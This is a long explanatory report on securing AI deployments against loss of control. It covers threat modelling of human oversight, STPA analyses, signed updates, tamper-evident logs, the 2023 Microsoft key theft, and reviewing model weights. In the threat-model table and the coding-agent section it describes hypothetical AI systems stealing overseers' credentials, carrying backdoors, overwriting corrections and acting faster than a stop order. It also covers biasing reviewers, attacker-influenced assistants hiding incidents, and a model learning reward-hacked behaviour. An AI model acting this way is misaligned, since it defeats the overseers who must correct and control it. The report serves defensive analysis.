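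Red teams, which test a system by attacking it with its owner's permission, used to draw these graphs by hand. This is impractical beyond about a hundred nodes, according to Sheyner and colleagues in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*. They instead used model checking, in which a program searches a system's reachable states for any that break a stated rule. Here the rule is that an intruder never achieves their goal, so each way of breaking it is an attack. They tried their tools on a small example network with a firewall and an intrusion detection system, so their test does not show how well the method would work on a large company's network.

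Critics object that such graphs grow too large. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so 30 facts give more than a billion. MulVAL, a tool that researchers at Princeton University published in 2005, avoids most of this growth by recording individual facts and the rules that connect them instead of states of the whole system. One rule might be that anyone with the release role can change the threshold if one approver is enough. Avoiding the growth this way depends on the assumption that an attacker never loses an ability after gaining it. That assumption would be wrong for Brackwell if, for instance, the company locked any account that had just changed a threshold, because the outsider could then no longer go back and edit the log.

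Large graphs also make repairs harder to choose. Sheyner and Wing write in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* that choosing measures to keep the attacker from the goal is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the graph grows. They treat it as a search for the smallest set of items that includes at least one from every attack, and use standard methods to find an approximate answer. Brackwell is small enough to solve by eye, since A alone or L alone is enough.

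### The German threat model of human oversight

An attack graph is built from a list of weaknesses and steps, which security teams often compile through threat modelling. The team draws a data-flow diagram, which shows where information passes between people and programs, then lists the threats, chooses countermeasures and checks the result for gaps. Ditz and colleagues, several of them at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, applied this procedure to human oversight of AI in general.

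The diagram by Ditz and colleagues has six elements: users, the AI system, the oversight staff, the software that helps those staff interpret the AI system, their superiors, and an external advisory board. It has five privilege boundaries, which separate users from the AI system and the oversight staff, and separate the oversight staff from the AI system, their superiors and the advisory board. Ditz and colleagues also identify three ways into the system: the users' login, the oversight staff's login and the superiors' access.

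To list the threats they use the checklist that distinguishes tampering from repudiation. It is called STRIDE, after the initials of its six categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example against oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acting under someone else's identity | An AI agent obtains an overseer's credentials and uses them |
| Tampering | Maliciously modifying data or a system's behaviour | A supplier's training data contains material that places a backdoor in the model, so that it misbehaves when a particular trigger appears |
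| Repudiation | Carrying out forbidden operations that the records cannot trace | A bribed overseer breaks the rules and alters the log |
| Information disclosure | Reading information without permission | An outsider intercepts what the AI system reports to its overseers |
| Denial of service | Making a service unavailable | A flood of traffic disables the overseers' software |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more rights than one should have | An AI system acquires rights that let it overwrite an overseer's correction |

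Applied to Brackwell, the checklist would probably put E1 and E2 under spoofing, A under tampering and L under repudiation. It would list all four weaknesses without connecting them. STRIDE is therefore useful for finding the basic events of a tree or the steps of a graph, but it is a poor substitute for either. Ditz and colleagues recommend following it with frameworks that trace an attack through its stages, and with ratings of how easy and how damaging each threat is. If a company rates each threat alone, however, its ratings will have the same problem as CVSS scores.

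Ditz and colleagues list six countermeasures: intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency, training and red teaming. The list does not include a log that neither the AI system nor its overseers can edit, even though altered log files appear in all their examples of repudiation. They describe the list as a minimal set that each organisation must extend.

They also apply the model to an eye clinic where an AI system suggests diagnoses from retinal scans. The clinic's doctors both use and oversee the system. The general diagram has a boundary between users and overseers, but at the clinic the same login may work on both sides. A company can miss this kind of overlap if it adopts the general threat model without redrawing the diagram for its own staff.

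### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Threat models and attack graphs cover harm caused by someone who breaks a rule. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step procedure based on Leveson's theory, also covers harm that occurs when everyone follows the rules.

1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the organisation wants to prevent, such as Brackwell paying refunds it should have refused. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, such as risky refund replies reaching customers without review.
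2. Draw the control structure, which consists of controllers, the processes they control, the actions they can take and the feedback they receive. Brackwell's engineers control the threshold through the settings service. The reviewers control the replies in their queue. The operations manager receives the change log, but nobody receives a count of the risky refunds that never entered the queue.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. For each action, the analyst considers whether harm could follow if a controller fails to take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) lists five parts of a complete description: the controller, the action, the type of error, the context and the hazard. One example is that an engineer (controller) raises the threshold (action and type) after the product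 team has exempted small refunds (context), so that risky refunds skip review (hazard).
4. Work out the causal scenarios, also called loss scenarios, that could lead to each unsafe action. The engineer may not know about the exemption, or may take the shorter queue as a sign that the assistant has improved. Each scenario then becomes a safety requirement, for example that anyone approving a change must see every setting that affects review.

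STPA can therefore expose the gradual loosening of Brackwell's refund controls, in which the right person approved every change. Conventional fault trees and attack graphs are less suited to this case because no component failed and there was no attacker. But STPA does not estimate how likely the harm is. It could also easily miss the forgotten account, since the analyst draws the controls that are meant to exist. An attack graph generated from a complete list of accounts would include it.

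*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the fourth step to AI. It provides prompts for each part of a control loop, including the controller's decision rule, its picture of the process, its sensors and any delays. The prompts cover a simple control loop in normal operation. They do not yet cover systems with several AI agents or systems that modify their own training.

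### An AI developer's internal coding agent

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed application to an imaginary AI company whose engineers use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes the company's own software. The researchers based the company on laws, real developers' published safety frameworks and other public documents, so their findings are hypotheses for developers to check rather than observations of any one company.

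The STPA analysis covers, among other actions, an order from the safety staff to stop an agent. The order is unsafe if it arrives after the agent has done damage. This can happen because the staff see the problem but take too long to decide, or because the warning is waiting in a queue. In the public documents that give a figure, human review comes about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. An agent can make many changes in that time, so the stop control can be useless even if every part of it works.

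Carlucci and colleagues added two methods related to STPA. One, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), examines a written plan for missing responsibilities. The public documents identify an executive who can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but no one with the authority to pause or restrict a model already in use. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that such a person may exist inside the companies, but an outsider cannot confirm it.

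Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to examine how ordinary variation in people's work can spread and combine. In the imaginary company, the same policies determine the agent's system prompt, its permissions, the rules for human review and the monitors' alarm levels. Over several months, staff grant more exceptions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, while the number of changes to review keeps rising. The same pressure to work quickly weakens all the safeguards together, producing a slow common-cause failure. This kind of failure can also happen suddenly, when a new model replaces an old one overnight and the monitors are still adjusted to the previous model.

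The FRAM analysis also revealed one way that review loses its independence. The agent supplies an explanation with each change, and a reviewer who reads it first tends to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. The agent's earlier work also accumulates in the tests and documentation that reviewers use as a standard, so any consistent bias the agent has may become part of that standard.

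Carlucci and colleagues decided against fault trees, which in their view trace accidents to failed components and need a clear triggering event. They also decided against probabilities, because there has never been a catastrophic loss of control over AI from which to estimate them. Both reasons are convincing for slow drift, but the first is too sweeping for a chain like Brackwell's. The basic events in that chain are misuses of permissions that work as designed, and a fault tree can include them because its gates do not require anything to break.

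Their methods also have drawbacks. Other analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. A language model proposed some of the scenarios, which may have skewed the selection. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the results because they had no operating data, so a developer can't tell from them what to investigate first. They also kept the model general because a full one would have been too dense to use. The objection about size therefore applies to STPA too. An analyst can leave out detail to keep the model manageable, but this risks omitting a weakness.

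### Parts of the system that belong to someone else

An AI system's supply chain includes the companies that provide its model, hosting, data and filters. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh use "cascade" to mean how effects accumulate as these parts pass information to one another. In their example, an employee tells a workplace mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the situation as a crisis, and a model writes a reply based on that classification. The passing complaint leads to a formal report, even though no single part of the system has obviously failed.

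An auditor who tests only the model would miss this cascade, and one who tests only the finished chatbot would see the report but not its cause. Neumann and Singh want audits to follow both the components and the organisations that control them, since each organisation usually sees only its own part. Brackwell has the same difficulty, because its developer does not know Brackwell's threshold and Brackwell does not know what changes when the developer supplies a new model. If the new model's replies happened to get lower scores from the risk classifier, fewer refunds would go to review.

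Neumann and Singh argue from examples and do not measure how often cascades cause harm, but they raise a problem for every kind of map. Some AI agents choose their tools while running, so the connections between components may not exist when the analyst draws the map. Building attack graphs faster does not solve this problem. An operator could restrict the agent to a fixed list of tools, which would make the map more reliable but the agent less useful.

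### Flaws that nobody has listed

Trees and graphs contain only the weaknesses that somebody thought to include. Reviews of past problems can add more. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) collects 31 types of hidden cost and risk from 60 studies of AI engineering. Many of these costs and risks go unnoticed until something goes wrong. No checklist is complete, but an analyst can partly allow for missing weaknesses in the calculation.

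Suppose Brackwell's analyst adds an unknown third way of getting the release role, with a probability of 0.05. The yearly risk of an unnoticed change rises from 2.9% to 3.8%. The added route nearly doubles the risk that remains if Brackwell gives each build job its own credential, from 1.0% to 1.95%. It raises the risk that remains if Brackwell requires a second approver only from 0.29% to 0.38%. Uncertainty about how an intruder might get in is a further reason to repair a weakness that every known route depends on. This benefit disappears if the unknown flaw lies elsewhere, for example if someone can alter the stored threshold without going through the settings service.

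STPA depends less on knowing the flaws, because an analyst can see that nobody counts the refunds that skip review even without knowing why a refund would skip it. The analyst still has to think of the relevant control and draw it in the diagram.

Penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with permission, can uncover flaws nobody had listed. It also produces evidence that a weakness leads to a real consequence, which a list of weaknesses does not. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf argue that testers should count more than break-ins as success. By their definition, testers have penetrated an AI system if they can feasibly make it behave in a way that defeats one of its operational objectives, under stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. An ordinary mistake by the model does not count, because no attacker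 caused it.

Their worked example is a hypothetical assistant that summarises security alerts and recommends how urgent each one is. An outsider influences material that the assistant reads, and the assistant marks a serious incident as minor, so no human analyst sees it. The outsider has not stolen a password or altered a file, so the system would pass a conventional test even though the control that should have brought the incident to a person had failed. Allahbakhsh and colleagues do not report results from a deployed product.

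In their procedure, testers first write down what the system is supposed to achieve, then identify which of its behaviours matter to that goal and who could influence them. They define failure before running the tests. At Brackwell, the objective might be that a person reviews every risky refund, and a tester might start with only a customer's account.

AI systems can respond differently to the same input, so Allahbakhsh and colleagues want reports to state how often an attack succeeds. For the same reason, a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. If Brackwell's testers tried the same attack 50 times and it never worked, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The result would also apply only to the model, settings and permissions in place during the test.

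## How updates are approved, signed and logged

The update path is the series of steps and services through which a new setting, program or model version reaches the running system. Anyone who controls this path can change whatever it delivers, including the monitors.

Suppose Brackwell wants its assistant to accept customers' photographs as evidence that an appliance arrived damaged. The change is a new program to handle the photographs and two new lines in the system prompt. An engineer writes both and a colleague reviews them. A build job turns the code into a package that the servers can run, and a signing service signs the package. Release engineers send it to a few customers and then to everyone. If refunds go wrong, they restore the previous version. The change log records each step. A minor weakness at any of these steps could let through a change that nobody approved.

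### Review and build

Separation of duties is the rule that no one can complete a sensitive task alone. Brackwell breaks it by letting people approve their own changes. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public specification for protecting software against tampering. At the highest level of its *Source* requirements, two trusted people must review every change to a protected branch, an official copy of the code.

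A two-person rule must not count automated jobs or dormant accounts as people. Otherwise, an intruder with both Brackwell's build credential and its forgotten account could propose a change with one and approve it with the other. An author might also alter the code after the reviewer has approved it, so an approval should apply to one exact version and lapse if anyone edits the code.

Reviewers read source code, but the servers run a package built from it, and someone who controls the build can add material that no reviewer saw. Build provenance is a record of how a package came about, including the source version, the build process and who or what ran it. SLSA's *Build* requirements have three levels above zero:

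- Level 1: the provenance exists. It can reveal mistakes, such as a build from code that is not in the official repository, but it is trivial to forge.
- Level 2: a hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance, which prevents tampering after the build.
- Level 3: the platform also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps that users write. This prevents tampering during the build, even by an insider or someone with stolen credentials.

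If Brackwell's shared build credential also gave access to the signing key, which Level 3 prohibits, any build job could forge the provenance of any package.

Build provenance does not cover the steps before and after the build. The open framework in-toto extends it to those steps. The project's owner signs a plan stating who may carry out each step, and each step produces a signed statement of what went in and what came out. A checker can then confirm that the build used the same code that came out of review.

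SLSA's *Supply chain threats* says that the specification does not address every threat it describes. Brackwell has a simpler gap. The photograph program goes through the build, but the two lines of system prompt go straight into the settings service, where a change needs only one approver. Even a company that protects its code carefully can leave an easy way to change what the assistant does if it doesn't send prompts and thresholds through the same process.

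### What a digital signature shows

Signatures depend on hashes. A hash is a short, fixed-length number that a hash function computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and for the functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

To sign a file, the signer's computer combines the file's hash with a private key, which is a secret number. The matching public key lets anyone check the signature but not make new ones. The check fails if someone has altered the file or signed it with a different private key.

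A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed this exact file. It identifies the person who approved a change only if nobody else can use that person's key. It does not show that the approver read the change or that the change was wise. If Brackwell's signing service signs every package that a build job sends, its signatures show only that a build job sent the package. The same limit applies to model files, which RAND recommends checking with hashes and signatures.

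### The Update Framework

Many update systems trust a single key, so a thief who obtains it can make every machine install anything. The Update Framework, an open specification that grew out of research into security flaws in Linux package managers, assumes that someone will eventually steal a key and tries to limit the damage. It divides the authority to sign among four main roles:

- Root specifies which keys clients should trust for the other roles. A client is the program that checks for updates and fetches them.
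- Targets signs a list of the files that clients may install, with their hashes and sizes. It can delegate part of this authority, for example by letting one team sign only the refund classifier.
- Snapshot signs a list of the current version numbers of all the targets lists, so that clients can tell which lists belong together.
- Timestamp signs a short, dated statement that identifies the latest snapshot.

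An automated process renews the timestamp frequently, so the timestamp key has to be on a connected machine, where it is easier to steal. A theft would do little harm because that key cannot authorise a new file. Staff should keep the root, targets and snapshot keys offline.

The Update Framework's *Security* page lists known attacks on update systems. The table applies five of them to Brackwell.

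| Failure | Example | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary installation | An intruder sends the servers their own package | Clients accept only files on a signed targets list |
| Stolen key | A thief signs a false targets list | Several keys must sign the list |
| Rollback | The servers receive an old, genuine version with a known flaw | Clients reject a version number lower than the last one they accepted |
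| Freeze | The servers keep receiving last month's genuine list and never learn of a repair | Each list has an expiry date |
| Mix-and-match | The servers receive the new photograph program with an old classifier, a pair that Brackwell never released | The snapshot specifies which lists go together |

The threshold is the number of keys that must sign. Suppose the targets role has three keys, each with a 5% chance of theft in a year, and a threshold of two. If the thefts are independent, the probability that thieves obtain at least two keys is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single key. Brackwell could also lose one key and still release updates. But if a tenth of thefts have a common cause, such as staff keeping all three keys in the same password manager, the risk rises to about 1.1%.

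The root role can replace any key, including its own. A new root file needs enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones, so a client that has been offline for a year can verify each newer root file in turn, starting from the keys it already trusts. The specification warns that safe recovery is nearly impossible if attackers obtain enough root keys to reach the threshold.

Expiry dates are harder to justify. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from Sigstore, a project that signs open-source software, calls the regular renewals they require the framework's most controversial part, because they address a fairly narrow threat. They also add a risk, because if the process that renews the timestamp stops over a holiday, clients will reject even genuine updates until someone restarts it. The inconvenience is probably worthwhile for monitors and other oversight channels,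 since without expiry dates, a monitor that has stopped receiving updates looks the same as one that needs none.

An attacker between the client and the server can still block updates, and the framework only ensures that the client notices. Its protections also depend on the code being correct. Cybersecurity Help, which publishes notices of software flaws, describes a version whose rollback checks did not work properly for roles other than root, so an attacker could make clients install the older software that these checks are meant to block.

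### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, engineers send an update to a small share of users and look for problems before sending it to the rest. When this check misses a problem, it is usually because the first stage was too small to reveal it. If the photograph program wrongly grants one refund in every 1,000 requests, and the first stage handles 500 requests, there is a 61% chance that no wrong refund occurs in that stage. Brackwell would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of at least one, and a reviewer would still have to recognise it. The company should also decide beforehand what result would stop the release, because engineers who want to finish can easily explain away a single bad refund.

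If the release goes wrong, the engineers need to restore the earlier version. Apertis' *system updates and rollback*, a design document for devices that are hard for technicians to reach, calls for a device to return automatically to a known good state after a failed update. In an early draft of an internet standard for updating devices, Moran suggests at least two storage locations, so that a failed update does not disable the device. But Moran requires devices to reject an old version even when its signature is valid, because it may contain a flaw that an attacker can use.

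A company can meet both requirements by releasing the old program again under a new, higher version number. Clients then accept it as an update, and the decision to go back needs the same signatures as any other release. Collecting those signatures delays urgent repairs at night. Brackwell could instead approve the return to the previous version in advance, with an expiry date. This would give the night engineer one safe option without the power to install anything else.

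Rollback also has to cover everything that changed. If Brackwell restores the old program but leaves the two new lines in the system prompt, the assistant will invite customers to send photographs that it cannot process. Engineers can avoid this by storing the program, prompt and settings as a set and rehearsing the rollback.

### Tamper-evident logs

Engineers need a trustworthy record of what changed so they can choose the right version to restore. Brackwell could stop the release role from editing the change log, but whoever administers the log's storage could still rewrite it. A tamper-evident log lets others detect rewriting, though it does not prevent it.

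The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 41. An intruder could hide the change by recomputing every later entry, so someone has to keep a copy of the latest hash outside the log. Suppose Brackwell's operations manager writes that hash down every Monday. If an intruder then changes an older entry, the recomputed hash won't match the manager's note. But the note won't expose an intruder who raises the threshold on Tuesday and deletes the log entry for that change on Wednesday, because Monday's hash doesn't cover it. To catch this, the settings service would have to send each new hash to an independent party before the change took effect.

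A hash chain is also slow to check, because confirming that one entry belongs to the log requires recomputing every hash from that entry to the latest one. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. The program hashes each entry, then hashes each pair of results together, and repeats the pairing until one root hash remains, so eight entries give eight hashes, then four, then two, then one.

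An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. In a log of eight entries, the proof for entry 3 consists of three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The checker combines these in order with the hash of entry 3 and compares the result with the root hash. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of about a million (2²⁰) entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long.

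A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains everything in an earlier version, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the manager noted the root hash when the log had four entries and it now has eight. The four old entries form the left half of the new tree, so

new root = hash(old root, hash of entries 5 to 8)

The log's operator supplies the hash of entries 5 to 8, and the manager checks that it combines with the old root to give the new root. If someone had changed entry 2, the operator could not find a value that passed this check.

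Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, describes a transparency log as an append-only list that has efficient proofs of both kinds and is the same for everyone who reads it. The log can't guarantee that last property by itself, because a dishonest operator could keep two logs, each consistent, and show one to the manager and the other to the servers. Independent services called witnesses make this harder by co-signing a log's state only after confirming that it agrees with the states they saw before. A client that requires several witnesses' signatures is safe from a split log unless enough of them collude with the operator. Valsorda also warns, in a passage reproduced in *building a transparent keyserver*, that logging without monitoring is like signing without verification. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, which mentions AI models among the newer uses, likewise says that the benefit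 depends on timely detection and response.

Sigsum is a design for publicly logging signed checksums so that the owner of a signing key can detect unwanted use of it. If clients accept only signatures that are in the log, a thief with the key has to leave a public record of every signature they want clients to accept. The key's owner can then find signatures that no employee made, but only if someone checks the log.

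A log cannot prove that nothing happened beyond what it records. *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026), a conference talk, gives the example of a person who publishes a list for their nutritionist, claiming that it includes every meal they have eaten. The talk's scheme calls for someone to verify this claim, but the example has only question marks in that role, presumably because nobody else sees all the meals. The nutritionist can confirm that the list has not changed, but not that it is complete.

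Brackwell could reduce this problem by having the assistant reject any new threshold that arrives without an inclusion proof. An unlogged change through the settings service would then have no effect. Someone who altered the threshold directly on the server would bypass that check, so the company would also need to compare the running settings with the log periodically.

### The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud email

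In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that investigators associate with the Chinese government, broke into Microsoft's cloud email service. It entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The main account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included private experts. The group used a stolen key to sign login tokens, the credentials an identity service issues to show that it has checked who someone is. The case did not involve AI systems or signed updates, but the mail service relied on signatures in the same way an update client does.

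Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced the signing keys for consumer accounts by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. It had no automatic alert to tell staff when a key was too old, so its systems still accepted this key's signatures in 2023.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why a signing key meant only for consumer accounts also worked for business and government mail. In 2018 the company began publishing both kinds of signing key in one place, but its standard code for checking signatures did not check which kind of account a key was for. The mail system's developers switched to this common source in 2022, wrongly assuming that the code made this check. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, the key would have stopped working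 a year before the mail system had the flaw.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. On 16 June 2023, its analysts saw alerts from a rule they had written for a log of mailbox access. Similar alerts had been false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. They had this log only because the department paid for a premium licence. The Commerce Department did not have one, and Microsoft could not supply the missing records because it had never collected them. Microsoft first told Commerce that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, but logs later showed access from 6 June.

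The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. It wrote that any one of Microsoft's failings might be understandable, but that together they showed a failure of the company's controls and security culture. The Board could point to other cloud companies that already had better controls. Google, for example, had redesigned its login system after a 2009 intrusion so that, where possible, it keeps a record of each credential it issues and can recognise a forged one even if its signature is valid.

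The Board could not establish how the group obtained the key. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that it had concluded its technical investigation. It said that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that the key had ended up in a crash dump, a snapshot of the failed program's memory. By Microsoft's account, staff had moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the group probably found it through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs showing the theft because it had not kept them long enough.

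On 12 March 2024 Microsoft added a correction to the same page, stating that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft still thought it most likely that the key had left the secure environment through operational errors and that the group had then accessed it through the engineer's account. According to the Board, Microsoft had acknowledged in November 2023 that its first explanation was inaccurate, but corrected it only after repeated questions. Microsoft had told the Board that the inaccuracies were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found the cause could not properly judge whether attackers could still get in the same way.

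The outdated key and the missing account check are well established, and fixing either would have stopped the thieves from using this key to open government mailboxes. The key was certainly stolen, but the suggested route is only one of 46 hypotheses that Microsoft investigated. Until the actual route is identified, engineers can't show that a repair has closed it.

The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to signing keys and keep those logs while a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. Under that rule, Microsoft would still have had its 2021 records when the investigation began in 2023.

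## How model weights differ from configuration settings

Signatures and logs work the same way for every file in an update, whether it holds a refund limit or billions of model weights, but a person can learn much less from reading the weights. Suppose Brackwell thinks its assistant grants refunds too freely. It could lower the refund limit from £200 to £100, a one-line change that any manager can check. Or it could ask the developer to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case conversations in which an assistant politely refuses doubtful claims. Fine-tuning changes numbers throughout the model, and nobody can tell by looking at them that they relate to refunds.

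### Six points of comparison

| Question | New refund limit | Fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can people list the options? | Yes, they are amounts of money | Only in theory, because there are too many |
| Can a reviewer read the difference? | Yes: £200 became £100 | A program can compute it, but the result is a mass of small numbers |
| Is the effect local? | Mostly, since it matters only where the program compares a refund with the limit | No, training on refunds can alter replies about other things |
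| Can people trace the change to an author? | Yes, if the log and credentials are sound | They can find out who ran the training, but not which person or example produced a given number |
| Can they undo it? | Yes, by entering the old value | Yes, by restoring the whole old file, but they cannot reliably remove one effect and keep the rest |
| What would a test have to cover? | A few amounts on either side of the limit | Anything a customer might write |

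RAND's *Model Manipulation* compares altering a model's weights to altering the source code of ordinary software, and warns that altering weights can cause silent misbehaviour that is hard to detect. The comparison is fair in terms of damage, but altered weights are harder to review because, unlike source code, they can't be meaningfully read line by line.

Training a model's weights on one task can also change its output on unrelated tasks. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on 1,000 samples of computer code, then asked it to continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. After only 42 training steps, a statistical test could distinguish its paragraphs from the original model's more than half the time. Training on code had changed the paragraphs, though not necessarily for the worse.

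Undoing a weight change can also be harder than restoring a file. If a flaw in a training environment rewards an unwanted action, the model can learn to take that action, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. Repairing the environment afterwards does not remove the behaviour from the weights, and restoring an earlier version of the model discards everything useful learned since.

The difference in scale is greatest in testing. Ten settings that are each on or off have 1,024 combinations, which a program could try in an afternoon. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Llama 3 chooses each one from a vocabulary of 128,256. A reply of 250 tokens could therefore take 128,256²⁵⁰ forms, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Nearly all of these are gibberish, and Gao and colleagues point out that only a few tokens are likely at each position. The set of likely replies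 is therefore much smaller, but still nobody can list them all.

### The size of a small update

A language model consists largely of matrices, which are grids of numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16,777,216 weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheap way to fine-tune such a matrix, which many developers now use. They leave the original matrix W alone and train two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

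new matrix = W + B × A

In an update of rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 32,768 numbers, so the update has 65,536 numbers, 0.39% as many as the original matrix. At two bytes per number, the file takes up 128 kilobytes, less than most photographs.

The small file can nevertheless alter every weight in the matrix. The weight in row i and column j changes by

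bᵢ₁a₁ⱼ + bᵢ₂a₂ⱼ + … + bᵢ₈a₈ⱼ

Each weight's change depends on 16 of the stored numbers, and each stored number affects a whole row or column of 4,096 weights. Because of its low rank, the update cannot set all 16.8 million weights independently, but a reviewer who judged the change by the size of the file would badly underestimate how many weights it affects.

None of the stored numbers has a meaning of its own. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A changes every nonzero number in the file, but the product of B and A stays the same, and so does the model's behaviour. It is also impossible to go through every possible file, because a two-byte number has 65,536 possible values and the number of possible files therefore has more than 315,000 digits.

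Researchers have begun to build tools that describe weight changes in words. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call such differences "not generally interpretable". They used artificial weight changes with known effects to train an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. The descriptions were accurate in two proof-of-concept tests, one on hidden behaviours and one on newly learned facts.

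*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a way to compare models without inspecting their weights. A program gives the original and fine-tuned models the same texts and ranks possible next tokens by how much the two models' scores for them differ. For Brackwell's fine-tuned model, words such as "unfortunately" and "receipt" might come near the top, which would give a reviewer a good idea of what the training was for. The method would be much less help in finding a behaviour that appears only in situations absent from the texts.

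### Cases between settings and weights

A system prompt is a setting, but the effect of changing it is hard to predict, as it is with weights. A reviewer can read the prompt, trace its changes and restore the old version. But if someone at Brackwell adds "be generous to loyal customers", the reviewer cannot tell from the wording how many more refunds the assistant will grant or whether it will also become more lenient about late deliveries. To find out, the reviewer would have to test the assistant on many conversations, as after a change of weights.

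Routing rules and adapter choices are settings that select weights. An adapter is a small set of added weights, such as the B and A matrices above, that an operator can keep in a separate file and attach to a model. A change from "refunds-v3" to "refunds-v4" is easy to read and reverse, but a reviewer sees only the file's name. Someone who replaces the file and keeps the name changes the assistant without changing the setting. An operator can prevent this by recording the file's hash in the setting along with its name. The operator should also require the same tests for a new adapter name as for a new model, because the effect can be just as large.

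Compression changes weights without any training. It usually means quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of values. For example, if a 4-bit format allows 16 values, from −0.08 to 0.07 in steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.0234 becomes 0.02. The model needs less memory and costs less to run, but its answers change somewhat. Nobody can tell how the answers will change by reading the rounded numbers, but an auditor who has the original file can easily check the rounding by repeating it with the same software and comparing the results. Fine-tuning is much harder to check in this way.

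### What a signature on a model file shows

OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, maintains free tools for signing models of any format and size. According to the package description, *model-signing 1.1.1*, a signature covers a list of the model's files and their hashes. The checking program verifies the signature and then recomputes the hashes. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced a version in which the user also specifies whose signature to expect, so a valid signature from anyone else is rejected.

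Some large companies already use the system. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. IBM offers signatures for its Granite models but still labels the feature experimental.

If the check fails, the user knows that at least one file differs from what the developer signed, but can't tell from the hashes how much it differs or whether the difference matters. The check would fail if someone doubled B and halved A, which doesn't affect the model's behaviour, and it would also fail after a change that made the assistant approve every refund. Compression changes the hash too, so a company that compresses a signed model has to sign the result itself, ideally with a record of the original.

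If the check succeeds, the files are the ones the developer signed, but the training behind them may still have been unsound. OpenSSF plans to let signatures cover more information, such as the sources of training data and the hardware used. Users could then see what the developer claimed about the training, and others could not alter the claim. Confirming the claim would require a separate check on the training itself.

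### Why training is hard to repeat exactly

Repeating a training run and comparing the resulting weights is normally not a workable check, because the weights differ even when everyone is honest. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the way computers round numbers, which can make a total depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice still gives 100. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

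Training involves enormous numbers of such sums. A GPU, the type of chip on which developers usually train models, splits a long sum among thousands of units that work in parallel, and different GPUs combine the partial results in different orders. Some chips also treat numbers very close to zero as zero, while others keep them. Different types of chip also generate different random numbers from the same starting value, called a seed. Two teams that follow the same recipe on different hardware therefore end up with different weights.

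Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, in which the same machine gives the same result every time, from reproducibility, in which different machines give identical results. Developers can already get determinism. PyTorch, a widely used training library, has a deterministic mode, though *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the mode's guarantee covers only one release on one platform. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes making both the training and the running of a large model deterministic, with little loss of speed, so that its engineers could find the causes of faults more easily. An outsider using determinism to check the model would also need the training data, the code and matching hardware.

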